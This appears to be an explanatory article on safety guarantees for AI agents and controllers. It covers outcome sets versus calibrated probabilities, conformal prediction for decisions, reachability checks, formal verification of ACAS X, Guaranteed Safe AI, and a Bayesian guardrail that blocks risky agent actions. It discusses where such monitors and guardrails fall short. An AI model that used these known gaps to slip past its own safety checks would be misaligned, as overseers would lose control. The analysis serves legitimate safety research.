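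A stronger guarantee that covers many safety properties at once requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household models. It is infeasible for the driving models because their condition number, which measures how much small errors grow, is between 10^7 and 10^8. The data required grows with the square of this number, so it increases by a factor of at least 10^14. The condition number is so large because the car stays in the same situation more than 99.9% of the time, and some transitions between situations have probabilities below 0.00001.

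For the driving models, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore accepted the weaker guarantee and used the observed frequencies directly. This assigns a probability of zero to any transition that never appeared in the data. A model with probabilities can thus exclude possible outcomes, just as an incomplete outcome set does.

Even the full guarantee would be of little use for rare failures. With a permitted error of 10 points, a calculated risk of 1% is consistent with a true risk of 11%. Reducing the permitted error to 0.1 points would take at least 1.8 million runs by Hoeffding's inequality. The guarantee also holds only if the chosen facts include everything that affects what happens next. If they leave out how long the stove has been on, for example, more data won't correct the model. And the recorded runs show how the agent behaves without the monitor, which may differ from how the agent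 behaves after a warning.

ProbGuard can still be a useful monitor, just as a smoke alarm can save lives without giving the probability of a fire. But a developer who uses ProbGuard can claim only that it reduced unsafe behaviour in these tests, not that the remaining risk is below a certain number.

### A wrong probability or a missing outcome

Suppose an agent plans with outcome sets instead, and the set for one action omits a way of losing a file. If the omitted outcome has a probability of at most q at each step, it occurs within H steps with probability at most Hq. For q = 0.000001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.1%. The bound adds the probabilities for each step, so it holds even if the losses tend to occur together.

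The bound has the same form as Hε, the earlier limit on the error in a failure probability, because leaving out an outcome of probability q is an error of size q. Over a fixed number of steps, the omission adds no more error to the failure probability than a wrong probability of the same size. But the omission can make "this plan never loses a file" false, whereas a wrong probability may only require changing "this plan loses a file at most 1% of the time" to "at most 1.1%". A user who believes the first claim may also see no need for a backup.

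If outcome sets are complete, they avoid some of the problems described above. A set that covers both the safe and the risky half of the states has to include failure, so the agent is too cautious in the safe half but never overconfident in the risky half. The agent also can't pick a plan whose risk the model underestimates. Anything the agent proves in a long simulation is still true, though the number of possible states may grow until it can't prove anything.

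An incomplete outcome set loses this protection. If the model omits "lost" from the outcomes of "move", the quick action looks perfectly safe, and the agent will use it for every file. The bound Hq must therefore use the value of q for the actions the agent chooses, which may be much higher than the average over the data. States missing from the data are a problem for both kinds of model.

For rare failures, a missing outcome is easier to detect than a wrong probability. A single lost file proves that an outcome set without "lost" is incomplete. If each move has a 0.002 probability of losing a file, there is a 95% chance of seeing a loss within about 1,500 moves. If the model includes the loss but gives it a probability of 0.001, no single loss contradicts the model. Even after 10,000 moves, a standard statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate has only an 84% chance of detecting the error.

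Large errors about common events are easy to detect. Hathidara's untrained agent was so overconfident that a few dozen attempts would have revealed it. But if the model omits an outcome with a probability of one in a million, it takes about three million steps to have a 95% chance of seeing that outcome, so most users never would.

Detection also depends on what the agent checks. If it only confirms that each file has arrived, it won't notice that a move has overwritten another file of the same name. When the first sign of an omission is a lost file, it is too late to save that file, but the modeller at least learns what to change. Once "lost" is in the set, the planner stops using "move". In a model with probabilities, the modeller can infer little from one loss about what the rate should be.

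## Can learned prediction sets replace calibrated probabilities?

Learned prediction sets can replace calibrated probabilities for an agent that wants to be fairly sure of a minimum result, but not for one that wants the best result on average. A planner can use them like outcome sets and prepare for every outcome they contain. But a learned set sometimes leaves out the outcome that occurs, so the plan's guarantee is still probabilistic.

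### From past errors to a prediction set

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common *split* version, which measures the model's errors on data held back from training.

Suppose a model gives each chest X-ray a probability of being normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. A hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients. It has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose X-rays it didn't use for training. It then does the following:

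1. Score each past patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means a bad prediction.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.70 for normal, 0.20 for pneumonia and 0.10 for COVID-19 gets the set {normal, pneumonia}.

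The guarantee requires the past and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent draws from the same population. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, the set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds for any model. A bad model has high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger, but coverage is still at least 90%.

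That 90% is an average over patients and over the past cases the hospital might have collected. With 99 past cases, a hospital's actual coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Coverage can also differ between groups. If 10% of patients have COVID-19, the sets could miss all of them and still cover 90% of patients. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly say these sets give "personalized" uncertainty. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual case.

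### Best on average, or good enough nearly always

Suppose a doctor can do nothing for this patient or order more tests. The table shows the utility of each choice on a scale from 0 to 10. The utilities come from a larger table, with four diagnoses and four actions, in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025).

| Diagnosis | Probability | No action | More tests |
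|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 10 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0.20 | 0 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0.10 | 0 | 8 |

If the forecasts are calibrated, 70% of the patients with this forecast are normal, 20% have pneumonia and 10% have COVID-19. The average utility for these patients is 7.0 with no action and 5.0 with more tests, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes no action. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast, so acting as if the forecasts were correct is the best policy that uses only the forecasts.

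This requires the whole forecast to be calibrated, not just the probability of the most likely diagnosis. According to Hullman and colleagues, the amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Split conformal prediction estimates only one threshold.

Suppose the agent wants the highest utility it can count on with probability 1 − α, known in finance as the *value at risk*. With α = 0.1, doing nothing has a value at risk of 0, because the patient has a 30% chance of being ill. Ordering tests has a value at risk of 4.

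An agent that has only the set {normal, pneumonia} can reach the same decision with the *max-min rule*, which picks the action whose worst result within the set is best. The worst result is 0 for no action and 4 for tests, so the agent orders tests.

Suppose such an agent knows only the sets and their coverage, and must prepare for the least favourable distribution consistent with them. Kiyani and colleagues prove that max-min is then the best rule if α is below one half. They also prove that if the sets are well designed, the agent does as well as one that knows every probability.

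*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof for a single case. The set contains every outcome for which the action with the highest value at risk, v, has a utility of at least v. By the definition of v, this set has a probability of at least 1 − α, so the max-min rule guarantees at least v. No set of that probability can guarantee more, because an action reaches at least its worst utility in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and v is the highest level that any action can reach with that probability.

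The utility an agent can guarantee depends on which outcomes the set includes. Suppose another patient has probabilities of 0.15 for normal, 0.70 for pneumonia and 0.15 for COVID-19, and α is 0.15. The sets {normal, pneumonia} and {pneumonia, COVID-19} both have a probability of 0.85, but the agent can guarantee a utility of only 4 with the first and 7 with the second.

A designer needs both the probabilities and the utilities to find the best set. *Risk-averse calibration*, Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, uses a model's probabilities to choose the sets, then adjusts a single number on held-back data until the coverage is right. Bad probabilities lower the utility that the agent can guarantee, but the guarantee still holds. So the method uses probabilities but doesn't need them to be calibrated. The sets are tailored to one table of utilities, whereas agents with different utilities can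 all use the same calibrated forecast.

### Which patients do the sets miss?

Kiyani and colleagues maximise the average utility level that the agent guarantees, and require coverage only on average over patients, so all the errors can fall on one group. Suppose the permitted error is 10%. Half of the patients certainly have pneumonia, while the other half are normal with probability 0.8 and have pneumonia with probability 0.2.

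If the sets had to cover each group at 90%, the agent would order tests for everyone and could guarantee a utility of 7 for the first group and 4 for the second, an average of 5.5. But only overall coverage has to reach 90%, so the agent can raise the average to 8.5 by giving the second group the set {normal}, doing nothing for them, and promising a utility of 10. The promise is false for a fifth of that group, who have pneumonia and get no care. Overall coverage is still exactly 90%, so this solution is better by the chosen measure. A hospital that objects could require 90% coverage in each group, an extension that Kiyani and colleagues describe.

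They tested risk-averse calibration on a database of chest X-rays with four diagnoses. An agent that trusted a calibrated forecast had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α = 0.02, risk-averse calibration reduced that share to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second test, the agent decided whether to recommend films to users. With α = 0.05, risk-averse calibration recommended 75% fewer films that users rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15%. In both tests, it had a higher average utility than the max-min rule with standard conformal sets.

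The high number of missed COVID-19 cases is partly due to the utilities. With the utilities in the table, an agent that gives a patient a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of having COVID-19 does nothing, because the expected utility is 6.0 with no action and 5.6 with tests. Most doctors would surely disagree with that choice, so the table probably understates how bad it is to miss the disease. If the utilities reflected doctors' priorities, an agent that maximises expected utility would also be more cautious.

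### Two objections

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. The set {normal, pneumonia} could describe a patient who is almost certainly healthy or one who has an even chance of pneumonia. A doctor who wants the best average result would often treat these patients differently and has no single best way to use the set.

This doesn't matter for an agent that only wants to secure a minimum level, because the max-min rule doesn't use the likelihoods within the set. Sets can also help people in ways the theory doesn't cover. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from a prediction set.

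The other objection concerns outcomes outside the set. The max-min rule ignores them, even if one of them would be a disaster. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise the expected loss in the worst case that the coverage allows. For an action whose greatest loss is L_in inside the set and L_out outside it, this worst case is

L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0),

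because up to α of the probability may lie outside the set.

Suppose the set is {normal} and α is 0.1. Subtracting the utilities above from 10 converts them into losses. No action then has a worst-case expected loss of 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 6 for ordering tests, so both rules choose no action. If the loss from failing to treat an illness is ten times as large, the worst-case expected loss of no action rises to 10, and Wang and Dobriban's rule chooses tests. The max-min rule still chooses no action, because its worst loss inside the set is still 0.

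Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with both sets of losses. With the original losses, their method had a slightly higher average loss than risk-averse calibration but made fewer critical mistakes. When they multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, the average loss of risk-averse calibration rose sharply at larger values of α, while their method stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. In a simplified driving task based on real road images, their method matched or beat every alternative on average loss.

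This doesn't contradict the proof by Kiyani and colleagues, whose agent cares only about the level it reaches with probability 1 − α, but it shows that this goal is a poor one when the remaining α includes disasters. Even with the higher losses, Wang and Dobriban's method only came close to matching the average loss of an agent that trusted calibrated forecasts. So if calibrated forecasts are available and the losses are right, using sets may gain little.

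The derivation of their rule assumes that the set has coverage of at least 1 − α for every patient, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across patients. If the misses occur mostly in patients for whom a miss causes the greatest loss, the average loss can exceed the calculated worst case.

### When the action changes the outcome

What happens to a file depends on which command the agent uses, whereas a patient's diagnosis doesn't depend on what the doctor does next. An agent that plans therefore needs a separate prediction set for each action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) shows that it isn't enough for each set to have the right coverage.

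Suppose an agent can choose among 20 commands for moving a file, and all of them would lose it. Each command's prediction set has 95% coverage, so it omits "lost" 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one set omits "lost" is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An agent that looks for a safe command will pick one whose set omits "lost" if there is one, so the optimiser's curse makes the set for its chosen command wrong about 64% of the time instead of 5%.

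Zheng and Jin instead require coverage for the outcome of the action the agent picks when it applies the max-min rule to the sets. They prove that this is enough to justify the rule, and that an agent using the best sets of this kind again does as well as one that knows the full distribution. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, their method for building such sets kept the required coverage and achieved higher utility than existing methods. However, their theory covers a single decision, while a planner makes many in a row.

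### Rare failures and long plans

For the file agent's "move" command, a 95% prediction set would normally be just {relocated}, because that outcome has a probability of 0.989. A planner that treated this set as a complete list of outcomes would conclude that moving all 1,000 files is safe, although the risk of losing at least one is 63%. The set's promised coverage applies to a single move, not to the whole job.

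The agent can cover a whole plan by dividing the permitted error among the steps. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the chances for each step (the *union bound*). If the total error for 100 steps must be at most 5%, an equal split allows each step 0.05%, or α = 0.0005.

Such a small α requires a lot of data. The threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and this rank can't be greater than n. So the agent needs

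n ≥ 1/α − 1 = 1,999

calibration cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every outcome, so it is useless for planning. With exactly 1,999, the threshold is the highest score in the data and depends on a single case.

Even 1,999 cases may not reveal a rare failure. If the loss rate is 0.001, there is a 14% chance that none of the 1,999 moves lost a file, and the set may then omit "lost". A plan with 100 moves would have a 9.5% chance of losing a file, nearly twice the permitted 5%. The guarantee is still correct, because it averages over all the calibration data the agent might have collected, but an agent won't know if its own data is unlucky.

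For 1,000 steps and a total error of 1%, the agent needs 99,999 cases, which is close to the 110,000 trials that the missing-mass bound gave for the same task. So conformal prediction doesn't avoid the need to observe rare outcomes.

The agent may need far fewer cases if it calibrates on complete runs of the plan. It gives each past run a single score, such as the largest prediction error at any step, and applies the usual procedure to these scores. A threshold with 95% coverage then applies to all steps at once, and 19 runs are enough to keep it finite. With only 19 runs, however, the threshold is the largest error in any of them, which may be too large to be useful.

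In either case, the agent must calibrate on data from the policy it will use. A new policy may lead to different states, in which case the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. This creates a circular problem for a planner, because it uses the sets to choose a policy but can't calibrate them until it has data from that policy.

### Conformal reachability

*Reachability analysis* works out which states a system could get into and checks whether any of them is unsafe. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine it with conformal prediction for systems whose behaviour has to be learned from data. Their method works as follows:

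1. Train a policy together with a model that predicts the next state. After each update to the policy, collect new runs with it and use them to improve the model.
2. Compare the model's predictions with 1,000 real runs, and use conformal prediction to calculate a margin of error for each step.
3. Simulate the policy from 2,000 new starting states. A starting state passes if no unsafe state lies within the margin of error at any step.

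The policy's training rewards small margins as well as safety, so the resulting policy is easier to verify. If a fraction v of the N starting states pass, the probability that a run stays safe is at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

The square-root term allows for the limited number of starting states, and δ is the chance that this allowance is too small. With the paper's settings of α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, the guaranteed rate is only about 83% even if every starting state passes. Runs could therefore fail up to about 17% of the time without contradicting the guarantee.

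The theorem assumes that the margins have the right coverage from each starting state, but conformal prediction gives this only on average. The errors might all fall on starting states that passed the check, which we can allow for by subtracting α from the first bracket instead of multiplying it by 1 − α. If every starting state passes, the result is still about 83%, but if only half pass, it falls from about 40% to 35%.

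Ma and colleagues tested their method in seven simulated settings, which involved balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane, flying drones and navigating around hazards. For the cart and pole, their policy was safe with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds of simulated time), while none of the five existing methods they compared it with had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, two existing methods had guarantees over similarly long periods, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still. Some existing methods earned higher rewards in other tasks but were much less safe.

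The union bound and a score for the whole run usually gave about the same results. The model's errors were similar at every step, so adjusting the margins to each step had little to gain. With α = 0.1, the 1,000 calibration runs are enough for a union bound over up to 100 steps.

### Choosing where to test

An agent could also save data by testing the states where its model is most likely to be wrong. But states chosen this way aren't a random sample, so they aren't exchangeable with future cases. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep a guarantee on how often a learned *reachable set* is wrong about a state. The reachable set contains the starting states from which a policy reaches its goal without breaking any constraints.

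The method builds on an earlier algorithm called Pick-to-Learn, which starts with a large pool of random examples and repeatedly moves the one the model gets most wrong into the training data. It stops when the errors on all the remaining examples are small. If it needed only a few examples, the model is probably right about most new cases, because a new case that the model got badly wrong would have been added if it had been in the pool.

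The original algorithm requires the right answer for every example in the pool. Deglurkar and colleagues want to avoid finding these answers, so they estimate the model's error at each untested state and correct the estimates using conformal prediction and a separate random sample. They reuse this sample after every update to the model, which could weaken the guarantee, but they argue that the model depends on the sample only slightly.

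They tested the method on a simulated drone race in which one drone tries to overtake another on the way to a gate. The full state has 12 dimensions, but they let only two, three or four vary at a time. The table shows upper bounds, at about 90% confidence, on the error rates of their method and two existing ones. For the robust method, it shows the setting with the strongest guarantee.

| Dimensions that vary | Active calibration | Existing iterative method | Existing robust method |
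|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9% to 10% | 5% | 0.3% to 1% |
| 3 | 16.9% to 17.2% | 5% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 5% | 1.5% |

The active method's guarantee is much weaker, but the figures aren't directly comparable because its bound covers both kinds of error, while the other methods limit only how often a state in the set is actually unsafe. The active method used at most 222 samples in a successful run, fewer than every alternative except a version of the robust method chosen to minimize samples, and it balanced the two kinds of error better than the alternatives.

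The conformal step accounts for 8 of the bound's 10 percentage points in two dimensions and 20 of its 21 in four. When Deglurkar and colleagues chose the states at random instead of carefully, they needed a similar number of samples and got a similar bound, but the resulting sets were less accurate.

### Planning with learned sets

With suitable prediction sets, the file agent can compute a safe region the same way it would with outcome sets. The agent still plans for the worst case in each set, but the guarantee is probabilistic, as it was for sets built from the outcomes seen in trials. If the chance that at least one outcome falls outside its set is at most 1%, the chance of losing a file is also at most 1%.

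Such a guarantee can't cover a plan with no limit on its length, because the errors add up with every step. Suppose the agent repeats "copy, verify, delete" until each file arrives, which takes about 1,010 steps on average but could take far more. The agent has to stop at a set limit, such as 2,000 steps, even if some files are still in the old folder. With a total error of 1%, the union bound allows each step an error of 0.0005%, which requires at least 199,999 calibration cases.

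Prediction sets also don't show that retrying will work, because they may contain impossible outcomes. If the disk is full, the set for "copy, verify, delete" may still be {relocated, unchanged}, which has perfect coverage even though the file is never relocated.

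## How have safety-critical designs combined the two?

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses probabilities to choose its advice, and researchers have checked that advice against sets of possible motions. Two proposals for AI systems combine chance and worst cases in other ways. In all three, the guarantee depends on whether the model includes the right possibilities.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

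The US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft already had to carry. If another aircraft (the *intruder*) comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an *advisory* about vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". It is meant to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

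*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers built an MDP from estimated probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. A near collision has a large negative score, and an advisory has a small negative score because unnecessary alerts disturb pilots. An optimiser used the MDP to fill a table with the expected score of each advisory in each situation. During a flight, ACAS X interpolates between table entries and normally picks the advisory with the highest score.

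If a near collision scores −10,000 and an advisory scores −1, ACAS X issues the advisory when it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one in 10,000. A planner with only outcome sets would have to alert the pilot whenever a collision was possible at all, which in crowded airspace would be far too often.

### Checking the advice without probabilities

The estimated probabilities could be wrong, and a check that used the same MDP would repeat any errors in it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore built a separate model of the aircraft's motion that contains no probabilities. In this model, the pilot may comply with an advisory in any way, immediately or after a delay, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

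For each advisory, they worked out a safe region: the positions and speeds from which no compliant response leads to a near collision. The planner described earlier finds its safe region by deleting states one at a time, but here the researchers could use geometry. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the method is as follows:

1. Draw the slowest climb that complies. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute, then climbs steadily. Every compliant response keeps it on or above this path.
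2. Around each point on the path, mark the zone that the intruder must not enter, which extends 500 feet to each side and 100 feet up and down.
3. Count the intruder as safe if it is always beside or below these zones.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level, and the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and closing at 200 feet per second. It comes within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds. By then, the slowest compliant climb has gained about 399 feet, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 299 feet above the other aircraft's starting altitude.

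If the pilot takes three seconds to respond, the model allows the aircraft to accelerate up or down at a third of gravity during the delay. In the worst case, the aircraft begins to descend and gains only about 111 feet over the 17.5 seconds. The advisory is then safe only if the intruder starts less than 11 feet higher than the aircraft.

Jeannin and colleagues proved that no near collision occurs in their model if every advisory respects its safe region. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They also derived explicit formulas for the regions' boundaries, so a computer can check an entry in the ACAS X table by simple arithmetic, without simulating the flight.

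### Billions of counterexamples

The table they checked in 2015 covers 648,591,384,375 situations. A situation is a counterexample if the table's advisory isn't provably safe but another advisory is. It is unresolvable if no advisory is provably safe, for example because the aircraft are already too close. With a three-second delay, 2.3% of the situations were counterexamples. The other 97.7% were either safe or unresolvable, so 97.7% isn't the share of situations in which the advice is safe.

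In one counterexample, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder, 1,200 feet above it, is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without advice, they would swap altitudes while still far apart, then pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levels off and the intruder descends to within 67 feet of its altitude just as they meet. Jeannin and colleagues report that the table's estimates of horizontal timing were a major cause, and that the developers were improving them.

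Many counterexamples are less serious because this check is too strict. It assumes that the pilot may follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it later in response to what happens.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore added a second test. An advisory passes it if a later advisory can still prevent a near collision. They ran both tests with 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's delays and accelerations, which produced the ranges in the table.

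| Check | Situations | Counterexamples | Unresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: first advisory may last forever | 649 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) with a three-second delay | Not separated from safe |
| 2016: first advisory may last forever | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion (about 8%) | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| 2016: a later advisory may correct it | 649 billion | 32 to 899 million (0.005% to 0.14%) | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

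The second row has a higher percentage because that check covered only situations where no advisory was already in force. The third row is the most useful for finding faults because its counterexamples are situations where even a later correction may come too late. In one of them, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher and descending faster. ACAS X tells the pilot to maintain the descent. After that, even its strongest descent advisory can't get the aircraft out of the way in time, but an instruction to climb at the start would have worked.

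An advisory that fails the test may still be harmless, because the safe regions are cautious and the model lets pilots do things that few would do. The check may also miss unsafe advisories, because it assumes that ACAS X has exact values for every position and speed, and it covers only the entries in the table, although in flight ACAS X usually interpolates between them.

Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three ways to combine the proofs with the optimiser:

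- give advisories outside the safe regions a prohibitively bad score in the MDP, so the optimiser avoids them
- check the chosen advisory during the flight, and replace it if it is unsafe
- add the safe regions to the score adjustments that ACAS X already makes in flight, for example when the ground is close.

The second has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but it requires an extra component. None of them can supply a safe advisory in an unresolvable situation, so ACAS X still needs the probabilities to choose the advisory least likely to end in a near collision.

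### Letting the intruder manoeuvre

The early proofs cover every compliant response by the pilot but only one course for the intruder, so they no longer apply if the intruder turns or begins to climb. This is a serious gap for a collision-avoidance system, because the intruder's pilot is also likely to react. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

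*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The proof covers the worst the intruder could do within fixed limits, whether or not it is hostile. In one set of models, the intruder can choose any vertical acceleration up to a maximum c and change it as often as it likes. In a separate model, it can change how fast it approaches horizontally, but it can't turn back.

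A larger outcome set makes it harder to show that an advisory is safe. If the level intruder from before, 4,000 feet ahead, may now close at any speed up to 400 feet per second, it could arrive after 8.75 seconds, when the slowest compliant climb has gained only 180 feet. With no pilot delay, the advisory is then safe only if the intruder is less than 80 feet higher, down from 299 feet.

For vertical manoeuvres, Cleaveland and colleagues keep the same safe regions but require the pilot to accelerate harder. If an advisory normally requires an acceleration of a quarter of gravity and the intruder can manage an eighth, the pilot must accelerate at three eighths to be sure of outclimbing it. The proof therefore holds only if the equipped aircraft can accelerate harder than the intruder.

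The guarantee to the pilot has also changed. In the earlier proofs, every compliant response is safe. In the 2021 proofs, some response is safe whatever the intruder does within its limits, but the pilot has to choose a suitable one, so a pilot who does only the minimum the advisory requires may still have a near collision.

So the outcome set was as much a modelling assumption as the probabilities in the MDP. Someone had to decide whether intruders could turn, and how sharply, even though nobody had to estimate how often they would. According to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026), a safety proof carries over to a modified system if the original could also reach every state that the modified one can. Removing possible motions therefore requires no further proof, but adding them does.

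### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. It has three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that shows how well the AI meets the specification in the model. The verifier's guarantee must be quantitative. It could be a proof that a violation is impossible, an upper bound on its probability, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

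The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column shows whether each level needs sets or probabilities.

| Level | World model | Sets or probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | Neither is stated |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Usually probabilities, which nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested against models that scientists have written | Probabilities, both within and over models |
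| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Probabilities |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Must cover everything the laws allow, as a set does; may add probabilities |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The largest possible set |

A simulator at level 1 can look realistic and still be wrong about what is possible. In *World Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found generated driving scenes with vehicles outside the drivable area and others where parked cars vanished between frames. If a verifier proved that a car is safe in such a simulator, the proof would be weak evidence that the car is safe on real roads.

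Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that models written by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, would reach level 4 or 5. This is hard to achieve. The 2015 model of ACAS X, for example, isn't a sound simplification of the laws of physics, because those laws allow aircraft to turn and the model includes no turning aircraft.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would itself be a generally intelligent system. They propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, any of which may involve chance, and requiring the AI to be safe under all of them. This has the same structure as a robust MDP.

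### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that no model of the world could ever be accurate enough. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but still valid. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, as in the earlier bound for a fixed number of steps. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, that bound is about 92% for a day but almost zero for a year. They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Each proof is then easier, but the daily risks still add up unless the model improves. Someone also has to justify ε, which is difficult if the errors come from possibilities that nobody has thought of.

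Their second reply is that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This shows at most that a good model could exist. The AI might plan with a model that no human could audit, and such a model would be of little use at level 3.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three, because critics can examine explicit assumptions. Anyone who read the ACAS X proofs could see that they assumed the intruder wouldn't turn, and later researchers relaxed that assumption. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and Tolmach and Klaus's warning about choosing the right model for software applies even more strongly to a model that includes people.

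By late 2026, researchers had built systems with all three parts in narrow settings. Conformal reachability, which uses a learned model, and the proofs for 123 software libraries are two examples, and neither has to predict what people will do.

### A cautious vote among theories

An agent may not have a single model that it trusts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *guardrail* that considers many possible models, called theories, and blocks an action if any plausible theory gives that action too high a chance of harm.

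The guardrail starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each theory before seeing any data. It then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

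Suppose the file agent has three theories about "move":

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that a move loses the file |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is normal | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The disk is failing | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| The new folder is missing | 0.01 | 1 |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 1.5%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and its bound is 5%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is 100%. The agent would then have to rule out a missing folder before moving anything.

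Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is never below the true chance of harm. The proof resembles the earlier one about a gambler who bets against a candidate loss rate. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, so the guardrail never drops the true theory.

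This holds even if the order of the data depends on the agent's own actions. If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule works once there is enough data. Under that rule, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

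Both results assume a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero, and a guardrail that can calculate the posterior exactly. The first result also requires a very small α if the true theory has a low prior. If that prior is 1%, for example, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0005.

### The exploding bandit

To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues used a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has a random subset of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that count. The agent doesn't know which features count, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 theories about which ones do. The game lasts up to 25 steps, but it "explodes" and ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding actions also tend to be the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

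With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The experiment therefore shows how α affects the tradeoff between safety and reward, but not that the cautious bound is better than an average.

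Every theory had the same prior, 1/1,024, so the 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. At larger values, the bound was still above the true risk more often than guaranteed. But with a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, which are the most important ones for a guardrail to block.

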